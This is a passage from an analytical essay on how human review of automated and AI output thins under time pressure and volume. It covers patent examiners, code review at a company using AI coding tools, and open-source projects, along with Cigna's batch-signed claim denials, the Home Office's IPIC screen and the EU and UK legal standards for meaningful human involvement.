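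Promotions also bring less supervision, so examiners might grant more patents because they become careless once nobody checks their work. Partway through GS-13, they gain the right to sign their first decisions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. But about two thirds of the rise in grants had already happened by the time examiners reached GS-13, before these formal changes. Supervisors might still have been relaxing their checks informally. Frakes and Wasserman reply that general carelessness should have reduced every kind of rejection, whereas obviousness rejections fell most. They add that, for informal checks to explain the results, supervisors would have had to tighten them again as examiners spent longer in a grade. Time pressure is the more convincing explanation, but the data can't fully separate it from reduced supervision because each cut in hours came with a promotion.

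Naito generalises the finding to AI oversight, concluding that review becomes more lenient as time per item shrinks. It seems fair to generalise that review becomes less reliable, but whether it becomes more lenient depends on which decision takes less work. Where refusing is quicker than approving, reviewers who are short of time could refuse more.

### Cutting time and adding a timer

None of this shows that a minimum review time would improve decisions. The patent result makes it very credible that promotion did harm by taking away hours that examiners were using to search. But it doesn't show what an inattentive reviewer, who had already decided not to spend more time, would do with the extra seconds imposed by a locked Approve button.

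The time difference in patent examination is also far larger than a 30-second lock on a button. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets almost 22 fewer hours per application at GS-14 than at GS-7, a loss large enough that it could lead the examiner to abandon whole lines of search.

A patent examiner's hours are also a budget, so an examiner who finishes an easy application early can spend longer on a difficult one. A minimum review time makes people spend that time on every item, whether or not the item needs it. In a separate policy proposal, Frakes and Wasserman recommend giving examiners more time, changing the patent office's fees and limiting repeat applications, but they don't propose a minimum time before an examiner may grant a patent.

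Even the benefit of giving examiners more time is an inference from what happened when they had less. The patent office added two hours to every application in 2010, but all examiners got them at once. The study adjusts for the year of each decision to remove the effects of changes like that, so it doesn't show whether the extra hours helped.

When total hours are fixed, a minimum review time can make reviews of difficult items worse. Suppose the team with 20 hours for 400 letters spends one minute on each of 300 simple letters and nine minutes on each of 100 complicated ones. With a two-minute minimum, the simple letters would take 600 of the 1,200 minutes, leaving six minutes for each complicated one instead of nine. Every logged time would meet the minimum, but the letters most likely to need careful reading would have lost a third of their time. To keep the nine minutes, the organisation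 would have to add five hours of reviewing a week or take 150 simple letters out of the queue.

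## Code review at a company that doubled its output

The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application when it promotes them. Reviewers can also lose time per item without such a rule, if the number of items grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a software company that set out to double its output with AI.

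Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which stay separate from the shared code until someone merges them. Before the merge, a colleague can compare the old and new lines, comment on particular ones, and ask for changes or approve. An approval without a written comment is a silent approval, and the reviewer may have read the code carefully or not at all.

### The target and how the company reached it

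The company sells customer support software to businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

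He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

Output reached the target in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. They don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The email had little immediate effect. Each developer's output rose when they started using the tools and kept rising as they used them more. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI, which is less than the doubling, but reviewers had to deal with the extra work whatever its cause.

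### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking the human share within months of the announcement.

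The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed near 50%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, that steady share means about three times as many silent approvals. The table shows what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work. Both this estimate and the table assume that the shares changed over the same period as the volume grew.

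| | Before | After | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9.0× | – |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× | 2.1× |

Of the 210 extra pull requests, 26 got a written comment, 96 got a silent approval and 88 got no human review. The calculation agrees with what He and colleagues found for the median reviewer, who wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout but whose silent approvals had roughly doubled by the end.

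Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more pull requests than before. The additional work seems to have been approved with a click or gone through with no human review, more likely because reviewers had no extra time for detailed review than because they had become lazier. The doubled load includes pull requests that no person reviewed. Without those, the load per reviewer rose by a factor of about 1.6.

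Reviews with comments didn't get faster either. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were merged without detailed human review. The overall figure therefore didn't show that pull requests with commented reviews were still slower than before.

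### Measures to set beside the number of merges

The company's count of merged pull requests rises by one whether a colleague studied the change for an hour, clicked Approve or never opened it. Skipping review can even raise the count, because changes merge sooner. The share of pull requests that eventually merged was no better as a warning, since it fell only from 91% to 85%, and a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review becomes more lenient.

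Review coverage, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed, would have shown part of the problem. But the company could have restored coverage to 89% by asking people to click Approve on the pull requests they had been skipping. Those clicks would not have restored the share of pull requests with a written comment, so the two figures are more useful together.

The number of pull requests per reviewer can give an earlier warning. It depends only on how much work arrives and how many people review it, so a company can forecast it from its productivity target. If the company plans to double output per engineer without adding reviewers, it can expect each reviewer's load to double and decide how to respond before reviews become less thorough.

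None of these measures accounts for the size of the changes, so time per changed line is also useful. He et al. had no record of how long people spent reading, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The average pull request grew from about 247 changed lines to 288 (the median is much lower because a few are very large), and total changed lines grew about 3.6 times. If the pull requests that people reviewed were of average size, 1.5 times as many reviewers had 2.8 times as many lines to review. Unless each reviewer spent more hours on the job, the time per line fell by almost half, so a change that used to get ten minutes would have got about five and a half.

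A line of code is a crude unit because AI tools may write wordier code, and a hundred lines of routine tests take less thought than ten lines that handle passwords. The measure is most useful for comparing the same kind of change over time.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and deciding in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. But a target for depth could backfire. If a company requires comments on 40% of pull requests, reviewers can meet the quota by typing "looks good", much as the doctors at the Saudi hospitals typed nonsense in the software's box for their reasons. It is probably safer for managers to monitor comment rates than to set targets for them.

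### Did the code get worse?

He and colleagues found little sign that thinner review had let more faults through. One sign would be more reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, but all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. Across the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly.

They also checked how often developers had to repair their own work. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository (where a project's code is stored) than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, which suggests that these developers were busier overall. The 0.5-point difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

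Reviewers also do not seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. After adjustment for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They were no less likely to get a human review.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a gradual decline. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Some of that growth may reflect the clearer titles that AI tools write, which made fixes easier to identify. Some of the fixes may also have repaired old faults. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell how many of the faults were new.

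The check on follow-up repairs covers only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 14 days, so it misses faults that a colleague repairs or that a customer discovers two months later. It also compares AI-written pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, so it could miss a decline in quality if review of both kinds had become equally careless. The finding that AI-written pull requests took longer to review has the same limitation, because AI-written code can get slightly more attention than other code while all code gets less than it did two years earlier.

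The thinner review may still have been acceptable. Half of the company's pull requests already got only a silent approval before the volume rose, and many changes are too simple to need a comment. By the end of the period, an AI tool was checking most pull requests. Mistakes in code are often easier to undo than mistakes in a letter that has already reached a customer. Late in the period, the company deliberately began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which is reasonable if the changes are low-risk and the AI reviewer is good at finding faults.

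But He and colleagues didn't measure how many faults the AI reviewer missed, or how risky the unreviewed changes were. Besides catching faults, review spreads knowledge of the code, so that more than one person can repair it later. A company that loses this knowledge may not notice until something breaks and nobody understands the part that failed.

The company could have learned more by asking experienced engineers to recheck random samples of merged pull requests from three groups: those that got comments, those approved without comment, and those that no human reviewed. Smear laboratories do something similar with slides that screeners have called negative. If the engineers found serious faults at about the same low rate in all three groups, that would be a good reason to accept less human review.

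The data also come from only one company, which had unlimited access to AI tools and many new repositories. He and his colleagues regard its gain in output as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Its reviewers may have come under more pressure than those at a company where AI raises output less.

### Fewer comments per line in open-source AI projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews, so researchers can compare thousands of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mainly proposes a way to test whether people understand AI-written research, but it also analyses reviews in 2,135 repositories from prominent AI projects. It compares reviews from early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with reviews from October 2025 to June 2026.

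Their results show why coverage alone can mislead. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the share reviewed by another person held steady at nearly 80%. But in those that people reviewed, comments on specific lines fell from about 4.0 per thousand changed lines in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026, or 46% of the earlier rate. Pull requests with detectable AI use had 1.4 in June 2026, or 36% of that early-2024 rate.

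Most of that fall comes from larger pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly totals can be used to calculate the change per pull request as well as per line.

| Reviewed pull requests | Changed lines, average | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, no detectable AI | 366 | 4.0 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no detectable AI | 603 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, detectable AI | 772 | 1.4 | 1.11 |

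Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, while comments per line fell by more than half. In June 2026, reviewers wrote about as many comments on an AI-written pull request as on any other, although the AI-written ones were longer. Perhaps reviewers give each pull request a similar amount of attention whatever its length, so longer ones are checked less thoroughly. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on. If such files became more common, the fall in comments per line overstates the loss of attention.

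The accounts that submitted the most work got the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% in June, so the arrival of new projects explains much of the drop. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone and did not check how much AI they used.

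### More agent-written code gets a human review

Another study found that review coverage was improving. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full history of 2,860 public projects that had accepted some work from coding agents for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests they merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for pull requests written by people, which stayed at about 14%.

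The improvement seems real, but it depends heavily on what counts as a human review. Agarwal and colleagues' coverage figure includes pull requests where the only person who looked was the one who had set the agent to work. On average across projects, this was the case for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. For 21.5% of human-written pull requests, the author was the only person in the discussion.

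Whether agent-written pull requests got much less independent review than those written by people, or much more, depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the person who set it to work is the author and has checked their own work. Someone independent then took part in about 25% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 48% of those written by people. If the agent is the author, the person who set it to work is an independent reviewer, and the 25% rises to about 66%.

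Treating the agent as a tool makes more sense for measuring oversight. People who asked for a change know what they wanted, which helps them check it, but they also want it to go through and may share the misunderstanding that produced it. An organisation that accepts their approval as the only review should at least report those approvals separately.

Other studies disagree for similar reasons. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that a person had written with an AI agent drew no comment or review from anyone else, against 19.8% of those written without an agent. But fewer than 2% of merged pull requests that an agent had opened under its own account had no human comment or review, presumably partly because comments from the person directing the agent then counted as someone else's. Their data are from 2025, and they suggest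 that developers may have given AI the easier tasks, which need less review.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories and found that people took part almost equally often in both.

| Study | What counted as human review | AI-written | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
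| Gao and colleagues | A comment or review by someone other than the author | 21% | 80% |
| Duma and colleagues | Any recorded review comment by a person | 30% | 31% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, June 2026 | A formal review by someone other than the author | 71% | 79% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | Any human review, including by the person who ran the agent | 88% | 86% |

The studies also cover different projects and periods, so their different definitions explain only some of the spread in their figures. Still, a company that compares its coverage with a published figure could reach almost any conclusion, depending on which study it picks. It will learn more by choosing one definition and using it to track its coverage over time.

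Agarwal and colleagues also found signs that projects choose which work to leave unreviewed. Projects that merged some pull requests without review skipped it for 69% of agent-written changes to tests but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. This looks more like a judgement about risk than general carelessness, although a faulty test can hide other faults.

### Comments and elapsed time as signs of depth

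A careful reviewer may find nothing wrong and approve without commenting. Duma and colleagues had no way to identify these silent approvals, so they counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed. They acknowledge that people may have inspected some of this code. Reviewers may also comment less because the code is better, or because an automated reviewer has already raised the obvious points. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

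Comment counts can also overstate how much people checked. In Duma's comparison, about 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. A reviewer may have read the code carefully before giving such an instruction, or may only have passed on an error message. The remaining comments include "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", which give no more evidence of checking than a silent approval. AI-written pull requests at He's company received 9% more comments, and some of the extra ones may also have been instructions to an AI tool.

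In the blog posts and forum discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, programmers also said that AI-written code often looks clean and professional, and some said that this makes reviewers less suspicious. If they are right, a reviewer can look at every line and still miss a fault. These are opinions, but they fit the overconfidence that Dissanayake and colleagues found in their coding experiment.

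Elapsed review time includes waiting as well as reading. In He's study, reviews of AI-written pull requests took 20% longer, measured from the first human review or comment to the merge. If a reviewer reads for an hour and approves, and the author merges immediately, the recorded time is close to zero because the reading happened before the first review was submitted. If another reviewer glances at the code on Friday afternoon, asks a trivial question and approves on Monday, the recorded time is nearly three days. Measuring from the opening of a pull request to its first review doesn't solve the problem, since that includes the time the request sat unread.

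The same ambiguity affects Agarwal's finding that the median time to merge agent-written pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. People may have been checking the code more carefully, or it may have spent longer in a queue.

A company can learn more from approvals without comment if it also records the size of the change and how long the reviewer had it open. Approving a three-line correction to a help page without comment needs no explanation. A reviewer who silently approves an 800-line change to the payment system 40 seconds after opening it almost certainly didn't read the whole change. A long time on screen is weaker evidence of how much the reviewer read, because they may have been at lunch.

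## Insurance denials and immigration cases: when a human signature counts as a decision

A software company can choose how carefully its staff review a change, but insurers and governments often have less freedom because the law reserves some decisions for a person. Courts and regulators then have to work out whether someone who signed off on a machine's output made a decision or just clicked through.

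### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna is one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. For certain tests and treatments, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay. When a doctor bills for one of these tests or treatments, software checks the diagnosis code on the claim against the list. If the code is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who signs the denial.

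Former Cigna employees said medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor there said, or a fifth of a second each. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

PxDx changed which claims were worth denying. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. For cheap tests, Cigna saved money by paying the claim. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which was too little to justify a review costing several hundred. The old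 procedure had therefore protected patients partly by making denials expensive, and signing in batches removed that protection.

One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland whose physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A more careful first review might not have helped him, since the second doctor considered his records and still followed the rule.

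### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. In a later article on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica attributed the average to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article shows the calculation. The timer may have run only while a doctor had a batch open, and so missed any reading done elsewhere.

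If the figure is right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, or about 3,000 per working day. At the average speed, all 121,000 would have taken her about 40 hours.

Like the average time that a workload cap sets, this figure can't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim. But it does limit how many claims can have received a longer look. If the average is m seconds, the share of claims that got at least t seconds can't be more than

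m / t.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have spent ten seconds or more on at most 12% of claims, and a minute or more on at most 2%. An accurate log that includes all the reading time can therefore prove that most items did not get a careful review. Longer recorded times would not prove careful review, since a doctor may have a claim open without reading it.

A time log also can't show how many denials were wrong. If the list of accepted diagnoses was sound and doctors submitted the right codes, most of the denials may have been correct even if nobody read them. Appeals are a poor way to find out, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 unchallenged. The chair of the House committee that questioned Cigna pointed out that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five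 refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. That success rate is weak evidence about PxDx denials, because those plans cover different people, the refusals concerned different treatments, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Cigna could have estimated its error rate by rechecking a random sample of denials, as smear laboratories do with their slides. A full review of 300 denials, with the patients' records, would have given the rate to within about six percentage points. Instead, according to ProPublica, the medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The company could have used these figures to detect cursory reviews, but used them to track output.

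A minimum review time would have been expensive for Cigna. At one minute per denial, 300,000 denials take 5,000 hours, enough to occupy about 15 doctors full time for the two months. Muney said reviewing each denial manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Cigna could also have responded by paying more of the cheap claims, as it did before PxDx.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. The review takes place after treatment, so it denies payment, not care, and patients who saw an in-network doctor should not receive a bill if a claim is denied.

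On its page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna adds that 94% of the claims subject to PxDx are paid automatically and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It also says that a treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans.

Most of these points concern how much harm the system did, and some are fair. But a small percentage of claims can still be a large number. If the 94% held in the two months that ProPublica described, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims. Neither percentage shows whether a doctor considered a claim before signing the denial.

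Cigna addressed that question in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side in the lawsuit that followed sets out its case. Cigna says that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other. If the figure were right, it would be hard to see how doctors could check the procedure, code and policy in that time, although a doctor who knows the policy by heart may need little time to recognise a wrong code.

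The two sides also disagree about what to call PxDx. Cigna says it is simple sorting software that involves neither algorithms nor AI. In ordinary usage, a fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm, though a very simple one. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again rejects the word "algorithm" but admits that it used PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary. That admission may matter more than the label, because the patients say that their plans and California law reserve this judgement for a clinician.

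### What the court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its doctors did make the decisions, since they were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the motion in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

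The plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to make the determination "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd found that this reading contradicted the plain language of the plans, even under the most deferential legal standard. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of the California law requiring a clinician's decision. In his view, doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

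The 1.2-second figure is still only an allegation despite the ruling, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Cigna can still show that the figure is wrong.

Drozd dismissed other parts of the case, including the patients' claim for the benefits they were denied, because they had not identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna submitted evidence that it had not used the system on their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. People outside an organisation can rarely tell how it reviewed their case, so they depend on the organisation's own records.

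The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so a patient could win on them without proving that a careful doctor would have approved the payment. A signature can therefore fail this legal test even when the decision is correct.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were due to question its remaining corporate representative in mid-October. The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut shares much of the evidence, and either could reveal how Cigna calculated the average.

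### California and Arizona require a clinician's judgement

The California rule in the Cigna case is older than the current wave of AI laws. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) reprints the rule, which allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. SB 1120 kept this rule and added provisions about software, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The amended section also covers reviews after treatment, according to the California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024).

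Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* summarises the additions. AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and decisions must draw on the patient's own medical information, not solely on group data. The statute applies to "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is only sorting software. It also requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical circumstances. A doctor who sees only a list of mismatched codes would struggle to meet that requirement, even with a minimum review time.

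Arizona's HB 2175, as published by the Arizona Legislature, requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The legislature's official summary (2025) gives the effective date as 1 July 2026 and describes the same duty for refusals of advance approval.

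Arizona in effect requires a separate decision on each denial. A director who signs 50 denials with one click has not reviewed them individually. A director who clicks 50 times without reading anything still breaches the duty to exercise independent judgement, but the breach is harder to prove because the record looks better. The word "solely" also leaves room for argument, because a director who glances at the diagnosis code before following the software's recommendation has relied on something besides that recommendation.

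Neither state sets a minimum review time. California does set maximum times, which *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (West Hawaii Today, 2025) lists as five business days for standard requests, 72 hours for urgent ones and 30 days for reviews after treatment. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but if claims increase and the number of doctors doesn't, they also push insurers to spend less time on each claim. The article reports that the state's Department of Managed Health Care will audit denial rates. A normal rate is weak evidence that anyone read the claims, though an unusual one could justify an investigation.

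A legislature could have set a numerical limit, as the federal government did for the number of smears a screener may examine each day. Such a limit is easier to enforce than a requirement of "independent medical judgment". But insurance claims vary much more than smears do, from a vitamin D test to months of cancer treatment, so no single minimum review time would suit them all. A more practical rule might require the insurer to log whether the doctor opened the patient's record, and let investigators judge the review time against what the record contained.

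Insurers must use a clinician to deny claims, but they can still let software approve them. This makes sense if wrongly refusing to pay does more harm than wrongly paying, and it again makes denials more expensive to issue than approvals. Drozd reasoned similarly when considering whether California's rule regulates insurance, concluding that requiring a clinician's review makes insurers likely to pay more claims.

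### A Home Office screen that made agreement easier

The UK Home Office made rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting one in its immigration enforcement tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool uses information about people to recommend which cases officials should act on and what they should do next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024.

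According to the Guardian's account of the training manuals, an official who rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their home country had to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons. An official who accepted it pressed a button and confirmed that other Home Office systems were up to date, without having to explain the decision. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based system that makes enforcement more efficient by prioritising work, and said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits. It declined to comment on whether the design favoured acceptance.

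The manuals are good evidence of what the software required, but not of how often officials accepted bad recommendations. Accepting a recommendation also isn't always a decision to remove someone, since other steps may follow. But a bad recommendation could shape those steps before anyone examines the case closely.

A small cost can change the outcome when an official is unsure. Suppose that an official thinks a recommendation has a probability q of being wrong, and would spend up to b minutes to avoid either mistake, whether accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one. If rejecting takes r extra minutes of writing, it is worth the trouble only when

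q × b > (1 − q) × b + r, or q > 1/2 + r/(2b).

Suppose an official would spend up to 20 minutes to get a decision right rather than wrong. If rejecting the AI's recommendation requires no explanation, the official rejects it whenever it seems more likely wrong than right. If rejecting it requires an explanation that takes four minutes to write, the official does so only when at least 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If the explanation takes ten minutes, the threshold is 75%. These numbers are invented, and few people calculate like this, but tired or hurried officials may behave as if they did.

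The extra work may also discourage officials from checking, because an official who looks closely at a file may find a reason to disagree and then have to explain it in writing, which accepting doesn't require. If managers count completed cases, officials who reject more recommendations will also appear slower. An official who handles 40 cases a day and rejects a tenth of them spends 16 minutes writing explanations if each one takes four minutes.

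There are reasonable arguments for requiring officials to explain why they reject a tool's recommendation. The explanations can reveal faults in the rules, and they make it harder for an official to depart from a rule because of prejudice or a whim. They take little time overall if rejections are rare. The hospital override rates show that people don't always accept a recommendation just because they would have to explain rejecting it. But an immigration official, unlike a prescriber, may see the tool's recommendation before learning anything else about the case.

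Requiring an explanation for every acceptance too would remove the difference, but hospital override menus suggest that officials would soon settle on a stock phrase. It might be better to ask for reasons on a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. If the software asks about one case in 20 after the official has decided, accepting and rejecting take the same effort on average, and officials have some reason to be ready to defend either choice. The Home Office would still learn from the sampled rejections, though more slowly. If it needed every rejection explained for legal reasons, it could at least stop counting the writing time against the official.

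### What European and UK rules require

European and British law also distinguishes human decisions from automated ones, but the binding rules are general and much of the practical detail comes from guidance.

| Rule or document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU | Limits decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects |
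| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Binding in the UK since February 2026 | Treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, and requires safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively |
| EDPS briefing on human oversight (2025) | Advice | Sufficient time for the people who review |
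| Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO | Advice | Manageable caseloads and records of how often reviewers override the system |

None of them gives a minimum number of minutes or seconds.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It doesn't define how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not law, but they indicate how regulators will apply Article 22.

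The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which does bind national courts. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, but did not say what rate of agreement between scores and loan decisions would meet that test. An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person sign at the end, because the machine's recommendation may already count as the decision.

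The UK replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A makes "meaningful human involvement" the legal test and requires anyone applying it to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. It doesn't mention review time. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful, so a future government could add a more concrete standard.

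Failing the test now has different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, a significant decision without real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, an organisation may usually make such a decision automatically if it tells the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A UK organisation whose reviewers click through everything may therefore be able to lawfully admit that the process is automatic and assign the reviewers to complaints instead. That might serve people better than a signature that wrongly implies someone has considered their case, but only if people complain, and Cigna's estimate of 5% suggests that many would not.

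Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A screen that makes overriding an output much more work than accepting it would fit badly with these aims, although Article 14 does not expressly forbid it.

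These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include several in migration and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also lists the pricing of health insurance, but does not expressly list the denial of claims. The Act wouldn't bind the Home Office's use of IPIC, because the UK is outside the EU.

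Article 14 contains one check that an auditor could count. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric feature, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for law enforcement and migration if they consider it disproportionate. Even where it applies, it doesn't measure how carefully the two people check the match, so two quick clicks might produce a complete record.

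The advisory documents address the conditions for careful review more directly. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends giving reviewers enough time, without specifying how much. The ICO warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs and can't show that they genuinely assessed them, their decisions may count as solely automated under the law. Ignoring this advice is not an offence by itself, but an organisation that gives each reviewer 3,000 cases a day, or can't say how often reviewers disagreed with the system, will find it harder to show that it met the binding duty.

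An override log would help to show this, but a screen like the one in the IPIC manuals would produce a log with written reasons for every rejection and none for acceptances. An auditor could study the cases where an official had evidently thought about the recommendation, but would learn almost nothing about those where the official might not have. To check the acceptances, the auditor would have to review a sample of the files again.

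## Planted errors and comprehension audits: testing whether reviewers understood

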